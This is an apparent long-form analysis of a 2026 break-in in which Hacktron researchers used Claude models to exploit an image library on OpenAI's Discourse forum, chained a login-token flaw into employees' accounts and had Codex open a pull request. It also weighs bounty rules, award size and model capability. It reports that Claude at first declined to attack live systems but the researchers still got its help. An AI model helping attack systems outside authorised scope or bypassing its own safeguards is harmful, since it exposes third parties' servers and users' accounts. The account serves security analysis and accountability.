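It also understates how much the account could see. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub controls reading code separately from merging changes. A company can require particular people to review a change before it takes effect. This protected the monorepo from alteration but didn't limit who could read it. GitHub grants read permission for a whole repository, not for individual folders, so an account that could propose an edit to a documentation file could probably also read the code stored beside it.

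Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Plumb interviewed, calls a repository of this kind a "monolithic target". Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania, told Plumb that the danger comes from giving one identity access to so much, not from monorepos themselves. He would give each coding agent its own identity, with only the permissions it needs, instead of letting it use an employee's.

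This is sensible advice, but a monorepo limits how far OpenAI could follow it. GitHub lets a company restrict a connected application to selected repositories, but if one repository holds most of the company's code, selecting it gives the application access to nearly everything. Avakian accepts that permissions offer limited protection here, and suggests keeping code that needs different levels of protection in separate repositories. OpenAI would then lose some of the convenience of a monorepo, which lets engineers and agents work across many projects at once.

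### How much anyone read

rootxharsh and colleagues write that they chose the pull request so as to prove their access "without allowing ourselves to learn any sensitive information". OpenAI's finding of "limited reading", as 凤凰网 translates it, covered metadata and code changes. Metadata is information about a repository, such as the names of its files, the authors of changes and their dates. When GitHub displays a code change, it shows the lines that someone altered and usually a few lines around them. Anyone who reads code changes is therefore reading some code.

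Another Chinese outlet, 第一财经, translates the finding differently in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026). In its account, OpenAI found limited reading of metadata and code, together with operations that changed code, and no wholesale acquisition of its internal code. The intruders therefore made code changes in this version, rather than viewing them as in 凤凰网's. Both translations could easily come from one English phrase in which "code changes" is ambiguous.

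The second reading is plausible because the researchers did propose a change. The first is also plausible, since they presumably looked at their own pull request after Codex opened it. The remark about wholesale acquisition does not appear in 凤凰网's version, and the outlet that printed it may have added it. Only OpenAI's original wording could settle these questions. CBS News says the researchers retrieved "key data on where the source code was stored and managed", which sounds like metadata and is compatible with both translations.

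Hacktron's statement and OpenAI's finding can both be true, because OpenAI was describing what its GitHub records showed and Hacktron what three researchers allowed themselves to learn. A coding agent generally has to open a file to edit it, and may search folders to find it. GitHub would record that as reading even if the researchers saw only a short message confirming the work was done. The researchers must also have seen at least the repository's name and the pull request, which they could honestly have regarded as harmless.

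According to 凤凰网, the researchers said they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data, after they had already sent the pull request. They must have seen something to realise this, though the repository's name and a list of its folders might have been enough.

Plumb writes that the researchers stopped short of reading any of OpenAI's source code, which goes further than Hacktron's own summary. If 第一财经 has translated the finding correctly, the account they were using did read source code, even if the three researchers themselves did not. Both Chinese outlets also write that the researchers could read files in the monorepo through ChatGPT. This describes what they were able to do, but it could be misread as a report that they did it.

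By their own timeline, the researchers spent at most two hours in the employee accounts. That is not much reassurance, because two hours is long enough to ask a coding agent many questions, and Avakian points out that these agents can navigate a large body of code far faster than a human attacker.

OpenAI is unusually well placed to check whether anyone asked Codex to find or explain confidential code, because it runs both Codex and the GitHub organisation and presumably has a record of the instructions sent from the employee's account. OpenAI's finding, as the Chinese outlets relay it, mentions only GitHub, so it leaves open whether the researchers read any old conversations in the employees' ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI later paid Hacktron and formed a partnership with it, which would be odd if the records had shown the researchers taking secrets. This indirectly supports Hacktron's statement.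 Most likely, Codex read what it needed for the edit and the researchers saw little beyond the result.

### Algorithmic secrets and model weights

Deutscher quotes the Journal as calling the methods in the monorepo "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The Journal's unnamed sources thought the model weights were probably kept elsewhere, but 第一财经 omits the "probably".

The size of the weights supports the sources' account. 凤凰网 says the weights consist of trillions of numbers. At one or two bytes per number, a single trillion would take up one to two terabytes. Software like GitHub's is made for text files that people edit line by line, and is poorly suited to storing that much data. None of the published accounts suggests that Hacktron reached wherever OpenAI stores its weights.

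A thief who takes the weights has a finished model. With enough suitable hardware, they can run it without having paid to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards through further training. However, they get only that one model, and newer ones will overtake it. Using stolen methods requires chips, data and skilled staff to train a model. A rival laboratory or a government may already have all of these, and could apply what it learned to every model it trained afterwards. Most criminals would therefore gain more from the weights, but a well-funded competitor might gain as much or more from the methods.

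Algorithmic secrets also differ from model weights in how much has to leak to be useful. Half of a model's weights would be of little use to anyone, but the idea behind an important method may fit on a page. Someone who has read that page can remember it, and the company cannot revoke that knowledge as it can a login token. If the weights had been in the repository, a finding of "limited reading" would have been almost completely reassuring. For algorithmic secrets, how reassuring it is depends on which pages someone read, and OpenAI has not publicly identified them.

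Someone who opened a few files to correct documentation would probably not have come across a secret, because a repository with more than a million pull requests and issues must contain a great deal of ordinary software. An intruder who searched for secrets with the help of a coding agent posed a much greater risk.

### Slack, email and ordinary users

The claim by rootxharsh and colleagues that they could "theoretically" have reached Slack and email holds only if at least one of these employees had connected those services. Hacktron does not indicate in its summary that any had, and the claim is not evidence that anyone read OpenAI's internal messages.

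The login fault also put the forum's ordinary users at risk, potentially a large number of accounts, as Bradbury notes. ChatGPT users who had never logged in to the forum were not at risk from the fault, because the forum held no token of theirs for an intruder to take.

The researchers apparently held some ordinary users' tokens. 凤凰网 writes that some of the tokens they obtained "even" belonged to OpenAI employees, which implies that others belonged to people outside the company. No report says that the researchers used those other tokens to open anyone's account. The number of people at risk depends on how many tokens passed through the forum and how long each one worked, and neither figure is public.

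OpenAI told the press in general terms that it had narrowed what the forum's login tokens could do and revoked the affected tokens and sessions, according to 第一财经. International Business Times also reports the revocations. Revoking a token shuts out anyone who has copied it but cannot undo what they have already read. OpenAI must have had some way of deciding which tokens were affected, even if it revoked every token the forum had received, so it could probably estimate how many accounts had been at risk. The coverage gives no estimate.

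In the statements these outlets relay, OpenAI neither reports nor rules out that anyone else misused the fault before Hacktron found it. The GitHub review could have found earlier intruders in the code, depending on how far back it went, but it would not have covered ordinary users' conversations. An investigation might also miss someone using a stolen token, because they can look much like the account's owner.

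An earlier intruder would have needed their own way into the forum. Three experienced researchers with a specialised AI model struggled to find one until the last night, so casual misuse seems unlikely. It is harder to exclude a government's hackers, who have more people and more time. Сизов quotes a commentator who asked what a state could do if three people could manage this, but nobody has produced evidence that a state did. OpenAI would need Discourse's help to look for such evidence properly, because records of any earlier break-in would be on Discourse's servers.

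## What Claude did and what the three researchers did

Cornelißen quotes the Hacktron researchers as writing that the hacking was not completely autonomous and that "skilled human guidance remained important". People chose the target and decided what to do once inside. Claude's only known work was on getting through the image decoder, the stage that had held the researchers up.

It is harder to say exactly where Claude's work ended. rootxharsh and colleagues write "we" for almost everything, including things Claude did, so readers depend partly on retellings, chiefly by Cornelißen, Trent and 李, in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. These writers sometimes disagree about who carried out a step.

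| Step | Who did it | On whose word | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing OpenAI and suspecting that the forum would lead further | The researchers | rootxharsh and colleagues | Whether a model helped them study OpenAI's services |
| Picking the image library as the way in | The researchers | rootxharsh and colleagues; Trent | Whether a model helped them trace what happens to an upload |
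| Finding that the installed library lacked security fixes | Opus 4.8 | rootxharsh and colleagues | How closely the researchers steered the search |
| Writing an exploit for weakened test conditions | Opus 4.8 | Cornelißen; Trent | How often the researchers corrected it |
| Writing an exploit that worked on a local machine | Opus 5, in about three hours | Cornelißen; Trent | Whether it started from Opus 4.8's unfinished work |
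| Adapting the exploit to Discourse's kind of server | Opus 5 or the researchers | Opus 5 according to Cornelißen and 李; the researchers according to Trent | Which version is right |
| Trial run on a Discourse forum of Hacktron's own | Opus 5, working autonomously | Cornelißen | How much the researchers prepared for it |
| Getting into OpenAI's forum | The Hacktron team | rootxharsh and colleagues | Whether a person or Claude carried out the final attempt |
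| Finding the sign-on fault and joining the two flaws | The researchers | Bradbury; Trent | Whether Claude helped |
| Opening the pull request | OpenAI's Codex, on the researchers' instructions | rootxharsh and colleagues | What exactly they told it to do |
| Stopping, and reporting to OpenAI and Discourse | The researchers | rootxharsh and colleagues | Whether a model helped to write the reports |

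Opus 4.8's discovery was narrow. The researchers had already picked the library, and the model found that it lacked existing fixes. The work was still useful because someone had to recognise what an ordinary-looking edit had fixed.

The disagreement over who adapted the exploit may only be about wording. Trent writes that "they" moved it to the kind of server Discourse uses, which could be shorthand for having told Claude to do it, much like Hacktron's own "we". Cornelißen and 李 both say the model did the work, and they are probably right. If so, nobody has described a human writing any part of the exploit.

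The AI system known to have acted inside OpenAI's repository was OpenAI's own Codex, and no published account describes Claude doing anything there. Headlines about Claude hacking OpenAI also leave this out.

### Whether Claude helped with the sign-on fault

No published account describes Claude finding the fault in OpenAI's login system. Trent lists the fault among the three researchers' findings, and 李 says Hacktron discovered it after the forum had been compromised.

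Some press reports do say that Claude helped chain the two flaws. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the team used Claude models to do this. The summary line of *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) says the researchers used Opus 5 to exploit the forum flaw and chain it with the login weakness. 李's opening says they expanded an image flaw into a complete attack with the model's help, although the body of the article separates the two discoveries. CBS News goes further and says the researchers used Claude to get into an employee's account.

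These are probably simplifications, since a reporter with one sentence for the whole episode will naturally write that people used Claude to do it. Kanchwala's article does not mention what the model contributed to the second half. The researchers also had the idea of getting from the forum to other OpenAI services before either model did any of the work described, since that was why they attacked the forum.

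But the evidence for human discovery isn't conclusive. rootxharsh and colleagues write that their research "led us to discover" both flaws, and "us" plainly included Claude for the image library flaw, so the word doesn't rule Claude out of the other discovery. The researchers had several hours between entering the forum and entering the employee accounts, with a capable model at hand, and it would not be surprising if they had asked it to explain a login token or read some code. Most likely, the researchers found the other flaw and combined the two themselves, perhaps with some routine help.

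### Vetted access and Anthropic's response

Hacktron used a special version of Opus 4.8 open only to qualified security practitioners, according to 凤凰网's account of the Wall Street Journal's story. Hacktron very likely got access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, though 凤凰网 does not name the programme. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that automatic safeguards detect and block prohibited or high-risk security requests, and that Anthropic invites legitimate professionals to apply to the programme.

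An exception like this is necessary because defenders often need an exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, and a model that refuses every request for one is of little use to professional security testers. But this kind of vetting mainly establishes who the customers are and can't by itself show that they have permission to attack a particular server. Hacktron's researchers were the professionals they said they were, and they used their access on a forum that OpenAI's bounty rules excluded. None of the published accounts gives the conditions the researchers accepted when Anthropic approved them, so it is unclear whether they broke those conditions.

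Claude at first declined to attack live systems, as Cornelißen and Trent both report, and the researchers still got its help.

Their access to Opus 5 is more puzzling. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic blocked exploit generation and penetration testing in the new model, yet Hacktron had a working exploit from it within hours of its release. 凤凰网 mentions special access only for Opus 4.8. The researchers' approval for that model may have carried over, in which case the block worked as intended. If it did not carry over, an ordinary customer might have got the same help that night, which would be much more serious for Anthropic.

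Anthropic seems to have made no public comment on the break-in. The articles by Johnson, 凤凰网, 李 and Kanchwala contain none, and Johnson mentions asking only OpenAI for one. A response would be useful for more than the question of access, because everything known about Claude's share of the work comes from Hacktron and Anthropic may still have records of the sessions. These could show how often the researchers corrected Opus 5, what files they gave it at the start and whether they consulted it about the login system.

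### What the researchers spent on AI

Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI usage, but published accounts differ on what that covered. Kanchwala, citing the Wall Street Journal, says it was for the OpenAI work. Trent says it was for all of HEIF Heist.

The AI bill for the OpenAI break-in was less than $3,000, whether that figure covers the break-in alone or the whole HEIF Heist investigation, which began with the Discourse flaw and so included the break-in. It is unclear whether the figure also covers the work on Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and the rest.

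An earlier bill gives some idea of what is plausible. *Security research & insights*, the index of Hacktron's blog, describes a test in which one of the company's researchers had an older Claude model build an exploit for an outdated version of Chrome. The model processed 2.3 billion tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. At about $1 per million tokens, the bill for this single difficult exploit came to $2,283, more than three quarters of the disputed sum.

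Kanchwala's reading looks natural on that comparison. Hacktron calls HEIF Heist a "multi-month investigation", and some of its attacks took thousands of uploads. Doing all of that for little more than the price of one Chrome exploit would be remarkable.

Trent's reading is also possible, because the first exploit for a flaw usually costs the most. Later targets used the same decoders, and Cornelißen reports that the models mostly adapted the exploit to a new target in a day or two. Trent also names the companies covered by the figure, while Kanchwala's article is imprecise elsewhere, calling libheif "OpenAI's image decoder". 凤凰网's much longer summary of the Journal's story does not mention a cost. This evidence is not enough to choose confidently between the two readings.

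Neither version includes the researchers' time. In the Chrome test, the researcher spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would add $3,000 and more than double the cost. The July work took three experts up to three days, and Hacktron's own software for running the models also cost money to build.

Kanchwala, again citing the Journal, writes that the operation took a fraction of the usual cost and time. That may well be true, but confirming it would require accounting for the researchers' labour as well as the AI bill, and comparing the operation with a similar one done by hand. The $3,000 bill is better evidence about who can afford to try, since it would not deter an attacker who already has the skills. The bounty alone would have covered it twice.

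### How much of the attack was Claude's

Trent set out to show that the headlines were exaggerated, but he concedes the main point in Claude's favour, which is that it took hours to produce the kind of memory-error exploit that used to take a specialist weeks.

The case that Claude made the attack possible starts with the researchers' position on 23 July, when they had a suspicion about OpenAI's login and no means of testing it. Weeks of specialist labour is a lot to commit to a suspicion, especially at a small company with products to sell, and the researchers might have found that the forum's tokens opened nothing but the forum. It is easier to justify having a model work on a guess for a night. Claude may therefore have made the attack worth trying, which can decide whether an attack happens.

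The opposing argument is that three skilled people did this using a tool. They gave Claude a problem with clear boundaries and an obvious test of success, since an exploit either runs a command or doesn't. Finding that problem took judgment, because they had to see that the forum mattered mainly for its logins, that the main Discourse program was a poor target, and that a rarely examined image format led to a more promising one. Someone without their experience could have bought access to Opus 5 the same evening without knowing what to ask it. Once the researchers were on the server, the exploit was of no further use, and they had to work out what the login tokens could open.

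A phrase like "Claude wrote the exploit" can also obscure how much human labour was involved. The Chrome test could be described that way, yet it took a week and those 20 hours of rescue work. VPNCentral credits the result both to the model and to an expert who supplied "the right scaffolding, patience, and target conditions". Nobody has published how many hours the researchers spent directing Claude in July. Hacktron's credits for HEIF Heist list four people as leading the work, "assisted by" the firm's own Hacktron Harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it working on a long task. If the researchers used theirs on 24 July, their own engineering accounts for some of what looks like Claude's ability.

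Both cases have some merit. In the second half of the attack, a break-in at a discussion forum led to a break-in at OpenAI. Claude has no known part in that half, which makes it the strongest evidence for the researchers' role. The strongest evidence for Claude's role is the speed of the first half.

Given time, the researchers could probably have done it without Claude. They had found ways to run commands on large companies' servers before such models existed, and an older post on Hacktron's blog describes taking over the chat program Element partly with an exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Debian's August fix did not cover the version the forum reportedly ran on, so a slower team could well have found the flaw still there in September. For people this skilled, Claude probably affected when the attack succeeded, and perhaps whether they tried it, more than whether they could do it.

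李 writes that frontier models can now do a considerable part of such work under human guidance, a middle position that fits these facts. How much guidance they need matters most to anyone worried about less skilled attackers, but it can't be judged from this case because everyone guiding Claude was an expert.

### Whether Opus 5 made the difference

The most quoted part of Hacktron's account compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. The researchers write that Opus 4.8 had struggled over several sessions, and that when Opus 5 came out, "we gave it the same problem and it succeeded". *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* (Collins, 2026) states in a summary line that the release "changed everything". Bradbury concludes that AI is moving quickly.

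The sequence is striking, but it involves only one problem and one success. A fair comparison would give both models the same files, instructions and budget, and let each try several times. None of the published accounts describes such a comparison. They do not give the number or length of the failed sessions, or the number of attempts Opus 5 needed. They also do not report anyone retrying Opus 4.8 afterwards to see whether it would have succeeded with another night.

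Opus 5 may also have had a head start. By the evening of 24 July the researchers knew which flaw to use, had a test setup and had an exploit that worked in weakened conditions. Trent writes that they gave the problem to a new session, so the model would not have seen the earlier conversation, but they could still have given it the files. "The same problem" might mean the original flaw or the half-finished exploit with a request to make it reliable. If it was the second, Opus 5 took three hours to finish a job that Opus 4.8 had partly done. The researchers had also learned from the failures, which probably helped them give better instructions.

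Opus 5's first success was also on a slightly different task from the one Opus 4.8 had failed. Opus 4.8 had failed to make its exploit reliable against Discourse's normal configuration. The exploit that Opus 5 produced in three hours ran on a Mac, which has a different kind of processor from Discourse's servers. This objection is weaker than the others, because by morning the exploit also worked on Discourse's kind of server, but producing a usable exploit still took longer than three hours.

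Tests published before the break-in give some indication of how well Claude models could hack. Yellow's *Claude Opus 4.8 Tops The Intelligence Index Yet Mythos Dominates Hacking* reports an internal Anthropic test on the Firefox browser, in which Opus 4.8 produced working exploits for 8.8% of the targets. Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model restricted to vetted partners, did so for 70.8%. SecurityWeek reports a different Anthropic test of Opus 5, based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically searches open-source programs for errors. This test measures how well a model can find flaws and then exploit them with little human steering. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, the top model at the time, at finding flaws, but was well behind at turning them into working exploits.

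These results can't be compared as scores for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 because the targets differ, and no published figures compare the two models on the same exploit-writing test. Anthropic describes Opus 5 in its documentation as "substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 across the board", with the largest gains in coding agents, computer use and long office tasks. A gain in exploit writing is therefore likely, since building an exploit mostly involves writing, running and correcting code over many steps, but this description doesn't establish the size of that gain. Anthropic also had reason to praise the model's general ability while assuring the public that it was less good at attacks.

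The Firefox figure makes one part of Hacktron's story more believable. A model that succeeds on about one target in 11 will usually fail on any particular one, so Opus 4.8's trouble with libheif was to be expected. If Opus 5 had been no better, and libheif was about as hard as a typical Firefox target, Opus 5 would have had roughly a 9% chance of success. Real improvement is therefore the better explanation, though one success doesn't prove it. The calculation is rough, because the researchers were helping the model and Anthropic's test may not have included such help.

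SecurityWeek ran a headline saying that Opus 5 "falls short on exploits" at about the same time that Hacktron got a working exploit from it. The headline compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, so it is consistent with Hacktron's result. A model can be well behind the best one available and still exploit a particular flaw, especially with three experts directing it. For a company whose server has that flaw, the model's rank matters less than whether it can exploit the flaw.

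Hacktron has run a better comparison of models. Its blog index describes a test in which it gave five models the same working exploit for another flaw and asked them to use it on a new target. Two frontier models succeeded and three open models failed. Because every model started from the same exploit, the result is some evidence about the models themselves. A similar test of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the libheif flaw would be fairly easy to run, and until somebody runs one, "changed everything" is too strong a claim.

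There is also evidence that Opus 5 was not uniquely capable. Hacktron credits "a frontier model like GPT-5.6 Sol" with cutting the time from first probe to control of a server to between one and three days during HEIF Heist. Those attacks were easier because the researchers already had a working exploit and understood the library. Still, a rival company's model could do much of the same work within weeks, which suggests that the break-in owed more to frontier models improving generally than to Opus 5 in particular.

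The better evidence for such a rise comes from the Chrome tests. Three months after the test with the older model, Claude Opus 4.6, Pedhapati ran a similar one on a recent version of the browser, which he described in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built its exploit from start to finish with "limited nudges", while the earlier model had needed those 20 hours of help. The models came from different companies and the targets were not identical, so this is not a controlled experiment either. But the same expert set both tasks and tracked how much help each model needed, and nobody has reported that for the night of 24 July.

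## Whether the testing was permitted and what the bounty paid for

OpenAI says its bug bounty did not allow Hacktron to test the forum, and Hacktron included that statement in its own timeline without disputing it there. The statement does not cover the takeover of OpenAI employees' accounts or the pull request, so how OpenAI regards those is less clear.

### The rules of OpenAI's bounty

No published account of the break-in reproduces the Bugcrowd rules that applied in July 2026. On its security page, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and leaves the details to the bounty page. OpenAI's help article *How to Report Security Vulnerabilities to OpenAI* refers testers to a policy that explains what is in scope and how to request authorisation. Outsiders could therefore ask for permission to test something the rules did not cover, but no published account mentions Hacktron doing so.

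When the programme launched in April 2023, researchers could test only systems in scope, and could use only their own accounts unless OpenAI gave explicit permission, according to a third-party summary, BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. They were not to access, change or use other people's data, including OpenAI's confidential data. If they came across any, they had to stop testing, file a report and delete their copies. TechTarget reported that attacks using stolen or leaked credentials were also out of scope.

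These rules were meant to help OpenAI tell good-faith hacking from malicious attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). OpenAI would refuse safe harbour to anyone who used threats or extortion. Nobody has accused Hacktron of either.

OpenAI may have changed its rules between 2023 and July 2026, so the 2023 version shows only what the later rules probably were. But bug bounty programmes normally ban entering other people's accounts, and OpenAI had little reason to drop that ban. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse of its AI products, which accepts problems that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Hacktron reported an ordinary security flaw, so its report belonged to the older programme.

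### What OpenAI said it was paying for

Hacktron filed its report through OpenAI's bounty programme, and OpenAI paid. But anyone can file a report through Bugcrowd, and doing so does not bring the earlier testing within the rules. Some press reports gave the impression that OpenAI had invited the whole attack. 凤凰网 wrote that Hacktron took part in the bounty programme, and that the programme offers a safe harbour to researchers who try to break into the company's systems. The headline by Waqas mentioned the hack and the bounty together.

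In a comment on the award, which rootxharsh and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI wrote that testing the forum was "explicitly excluded" from the programme, and that the award recognised "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". That finding was the login fault. OpenAI therefore paid for the discovery without endorsing how Hacktron made it. This is reasonable for a company that wants to hear about flaws however people find them, but doesn't want to encourage attacks on its suppliers.

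It is not clear when OpenAI excluded the forum. In a forum thread from the launch, *OpenAI is now offering a Bug Bounty Program*, a member asked for the site to be listed as out of scope, partly because it ran on Discourse, and evidently believed it was not yet listed. OpenAI had three years to add it before Hacktron's attack. Hacktron had good reason to object if the exclusion came after the attack, but it published OpenAI's comment as it stood.

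Hacktron emphasises that it reported promptly, made a harmless demonstration and then stopped. These points are relevant to whether the researchers acted in good faith, but they don't establish that the researchers had permission. Hacktron does not claim in its summary or timeline that they did.

### Entering the forum

If the forum was excluded, nothing in OpenAI's bounty allowed Hacktron to break into it. The server also belonged to Discourse, and the main reason for the exclusion is probably that OpenAI could not waive Discourse's right to object. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium gave a more general reason in 2023, telling SiliconANGLE that a limited scope helps a company follow up on every report.

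Discourse has its own programme on HackerOne, where Hacktron reported the image flaw on 25 July. Such programmes commonly let researchers test the company's software on their own copies. Hacktron had already done that, and a successful attack on its own copy would normally be enough to prove a flaw in Discourse. The published accounts do not give Discourse's rules on breaking into a customer's live forum, which is different from testing a copy. HackerOne has a standard safe harbour, the Gold Standard, which CyberScoop describes as giving researchers wider legal freedom. It is not publicly known whether Discourse had adopted it, or whether it would have covered OpenAI's forum.

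Discourse's public comments are about the repair, and in the published accounts it has neither approved nor condemned the break-in. Hacktron's timeline lists no payment from Discourse. The speed of the fix doesn't show what Discourse thought of the break-in, because a company would fix such a flaw quickly even if it was angry about how it had learned of it.

The researchers had a practical reason for attacking the live site. They suspected a weakness in the connection between the forum and OpenAI's login, which they could not have tested fully on a private forum with no OpenAI users. They could have reported the image flaw to Discourse and asked OpenAI for permission to investigate the rest, but OpenAI might have ignored an unproven suspicion, and Discourse's repair would have closed their way in. Those risks explain why a researcher might prefer to go ahead without asking, but they don't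 amount to permission.

Hacktron's claim to have reported "immediately" is also weaker for Discourse than for OpenAI. Hacktron gives no time for the Discourse report, but lists it after OpenAI's reply of 22:49 UTC. If the list is chronological, Discourse went nearly 17 hours or longer without learning that outsiders had taken control of one of its servers. The list may not be chronological, but Hacktron arguably should have told Discourse first, because it had entered Discourse's server.

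### Taking over the employees' accounts

The login fault was in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI rewarded its discovery. But permission to look for a flaw did not cover using it to enter other people's accounts, which required OpenAI's explicit consent under the 2023 rules. Hacktron's timeline shows no reply from OpenAI until several hours after the team had used the employees' accounts, and it does not mention consent.

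The exclusion of stolen credentials may also apply, since the researchers used login tokens taken from the forum's server. OpenAI probably wrote that rule to stop people from submitting leaked passwords without finding any flaw. Here the flaw was that the forum's tokens worked on ChatGPT, so Hacktron could fairly argue that the rule was meant for something else. The ban on using other people's accounts would still apply.

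Hacktron says it went into the accounts "to demonstrate the practical impact" of the flaw. It could have demonstrated the basic flaw with its own account, by showing that a login meant for the forum also worked on ChatGPT. Entering an employee's account also proved that the flaw led to private code. This helped show how serious the flaw was, but OpenAI could have checked for itself which services its employees had connected. The researchers' best argument is urgency, because a security team that receives a report in the middle of the night may not grasp how serious it is, and evidence from employees' accounts is hard to ignore. But the researchers also contacted friends at OpenAI directly, which they could have done without entering anyone's account.

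Taking over employee accounts is the hardest of Hacktron's actions to defend under the rules known from 2023, but OpenAI's comment objected only to the actions against Discourse. OpenAI may have accepted the takeovers as part of a useful demonstration, or it may have limited its comment to what the award covered. The published reports don't include the views of the employees whose accounts Hacktron entered.

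### Opening the pull request after the first report

The researchers opened the pull request after reporting the login fault, while they were still waiting for an answer. The 2023 rules, as BestHub summarises them, don't forbid all testing after a first report, and researchers often add evidence to a filed report. The rules do require researchers to stop once they are exposed to other people's data or OpenAI's confidential data.

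On a strict reading of these rules, the researchers should have stopped when they found other users' login tokens on the forum's server. A more generous reading would allow them to continue until they saw that an employee's account gave access to private code. They went past both points and created the pull request, though they stopped well short of what an intruder could have done.

The pull request itself did little harm, and because OpenAI didn't accept it, Hacktron arguably never modified OpenAI's code. But the 2023 rules also banned "using" other people's data, and the researchers needed an employee's Codex and a private repository to make the request. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have counted a rejected pull request as a violation in itself.

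Bounty programmes partly create this problem, because they limit how far researchers may go while rewarding them for proving that a flaw is serious. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, under changes OpenAI made in November, high-quality reports can earn a larger payment. OpenAI explained that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers see a flaw's impact. A researcher who has found a login fault has an incentive to show that it gives access to something important, even when the rules require them to stop. OpenAI could reduce that temptation by providing dummy employee accounts for such demonstrations.

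The 2023 rules also required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, normally within 90 days. Hacktron's post is dated 50 days after the first report. The post includes OpenAI's comment on the award, so OpenAI very likely knew about the post in advance and accepted its publication.

OpenAI has not publicly said whether its safe harbour covered any of Hacktron's work. A researcher who works outside a bounty's rules loses that protection but has not necessarily broken the law. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not prevent a company from suing, and Indian law may also apply to researchers working in India. None of the published accounts reports a court ruling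 or legal action by either company.

### Whether $6,500 was too little

The best-known complaint about the reward comes from the commentator Theo Jaffee, who argued, as Trent relays it, that the researchers would have received far more by selling the attack to someone who wanted to copy the monorepo. Jaffee suggested figures of "1,000 times" the bounty, which would be $6.5 million, and "$100 million". The gap between these figures suggests that they are guesses rather than market prices. Trent thinks the important point, whatever the exact multiple, is how small the reward was compared with the value of what the flaw exposed.

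Jaffee's comparison is useful for judging how much OpenAI had to lose, but it is a poor way to set a bounty. A company running a bounty pays for information that lets it repair a flaw, whereas a buyer of stolen code pays for the code itself and has to offer enough to persuade the seller to commit a serious crime. If the company matched the value of everything the flaw might expose, it would pay enormous sums for fairly ordinary mistakes. OpenAI also paid the $6,500 only for the login fault, not for the whole route from the forum to the code.

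Trent is right, though, that another team might not have reported the flaw. A larger bounty would probably do little to deter someone willing to steal, because a criminal buyer could still pay more. It could have more influence on which company's systems honest researchers choose to examine. Meta and Apple had paid Jaiswal far more, though for different flaws, which suggests that OpenAI's reward was low even compared with other legitimate bounties.

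In 2023 OpenAI's programme paid between $200 and $6,500 for an individual flaw, with a maximum of $20,000, according to TechTarget. Hacktron's $6,500 award was at the top of that ordinary range. OpenAI later raised the maximum for exceptional findings to $100,000, of which Hacktron's award was 6.5%. Pogorelec writes that such findings "remain" eligible for up to that amount under the November rules, which implies that the limit was already that high before the change.

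The ordinary limit was probably still $6,500 when OpenAI paid Hacktron. In November OpenAI raised the limit for critical flaws in its main products to $30,000, about 4.6 times as much. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws rose more than fourfold on average. The similar increases suggest that the limit had stayed at $6,500 until then, but they don't prove it.

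If this is right, OpenAI paid Hacktron the most it normally paid for a flaw, but did not treat the finding as exceptional. It has not publicly explained why. It may have considered the flaw a simple configuration error, or reduced the award because Hacktron reached it through an excluded system. OpenAI describes its rewards in another policy as "subject to our published rules and discretion", so it was free to do either. But a flaw that led from a help forum to the company's main repository seems a strong candidate for an exceptional award. The critics have a better case on this point than on what a criminal might have paid.

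### The higher rewards of November

OpenAI announced the new rates in early November, two months after paying Hacktron. With bonuses, an exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000. The bonuses include a five-tier loyalty scheme and extra money for testing newly launched features.

OpenAI applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Hacktron's award of 1 September was too old to qualify. If OpenAI had settled the report about five weeks later, Hacktron might have received several times as much.

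Neither Pogorelec nor OpenAI, in the statements quoted there, connects the increase with Hacktron. OpenAI was expanding its work with outside researchers more generally at the time. On 2 November, it announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that the security firm Cathedral would test its defences alongside OpenAI staff. The post also mentioned the bounty changes.

Pogorelec's report does not mention any change to the forum's exclusion. But four days after the Cathedral announcement, OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron, which will examine how securely OpenAI's systems connect to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The login fault was in a connection of this kind. Such an agreement lets OpenAI decide in advance which employee accounts the researchers may enter and when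 they must stop. Hacktron would still need a supplier's consent to break into that supplier's servers.
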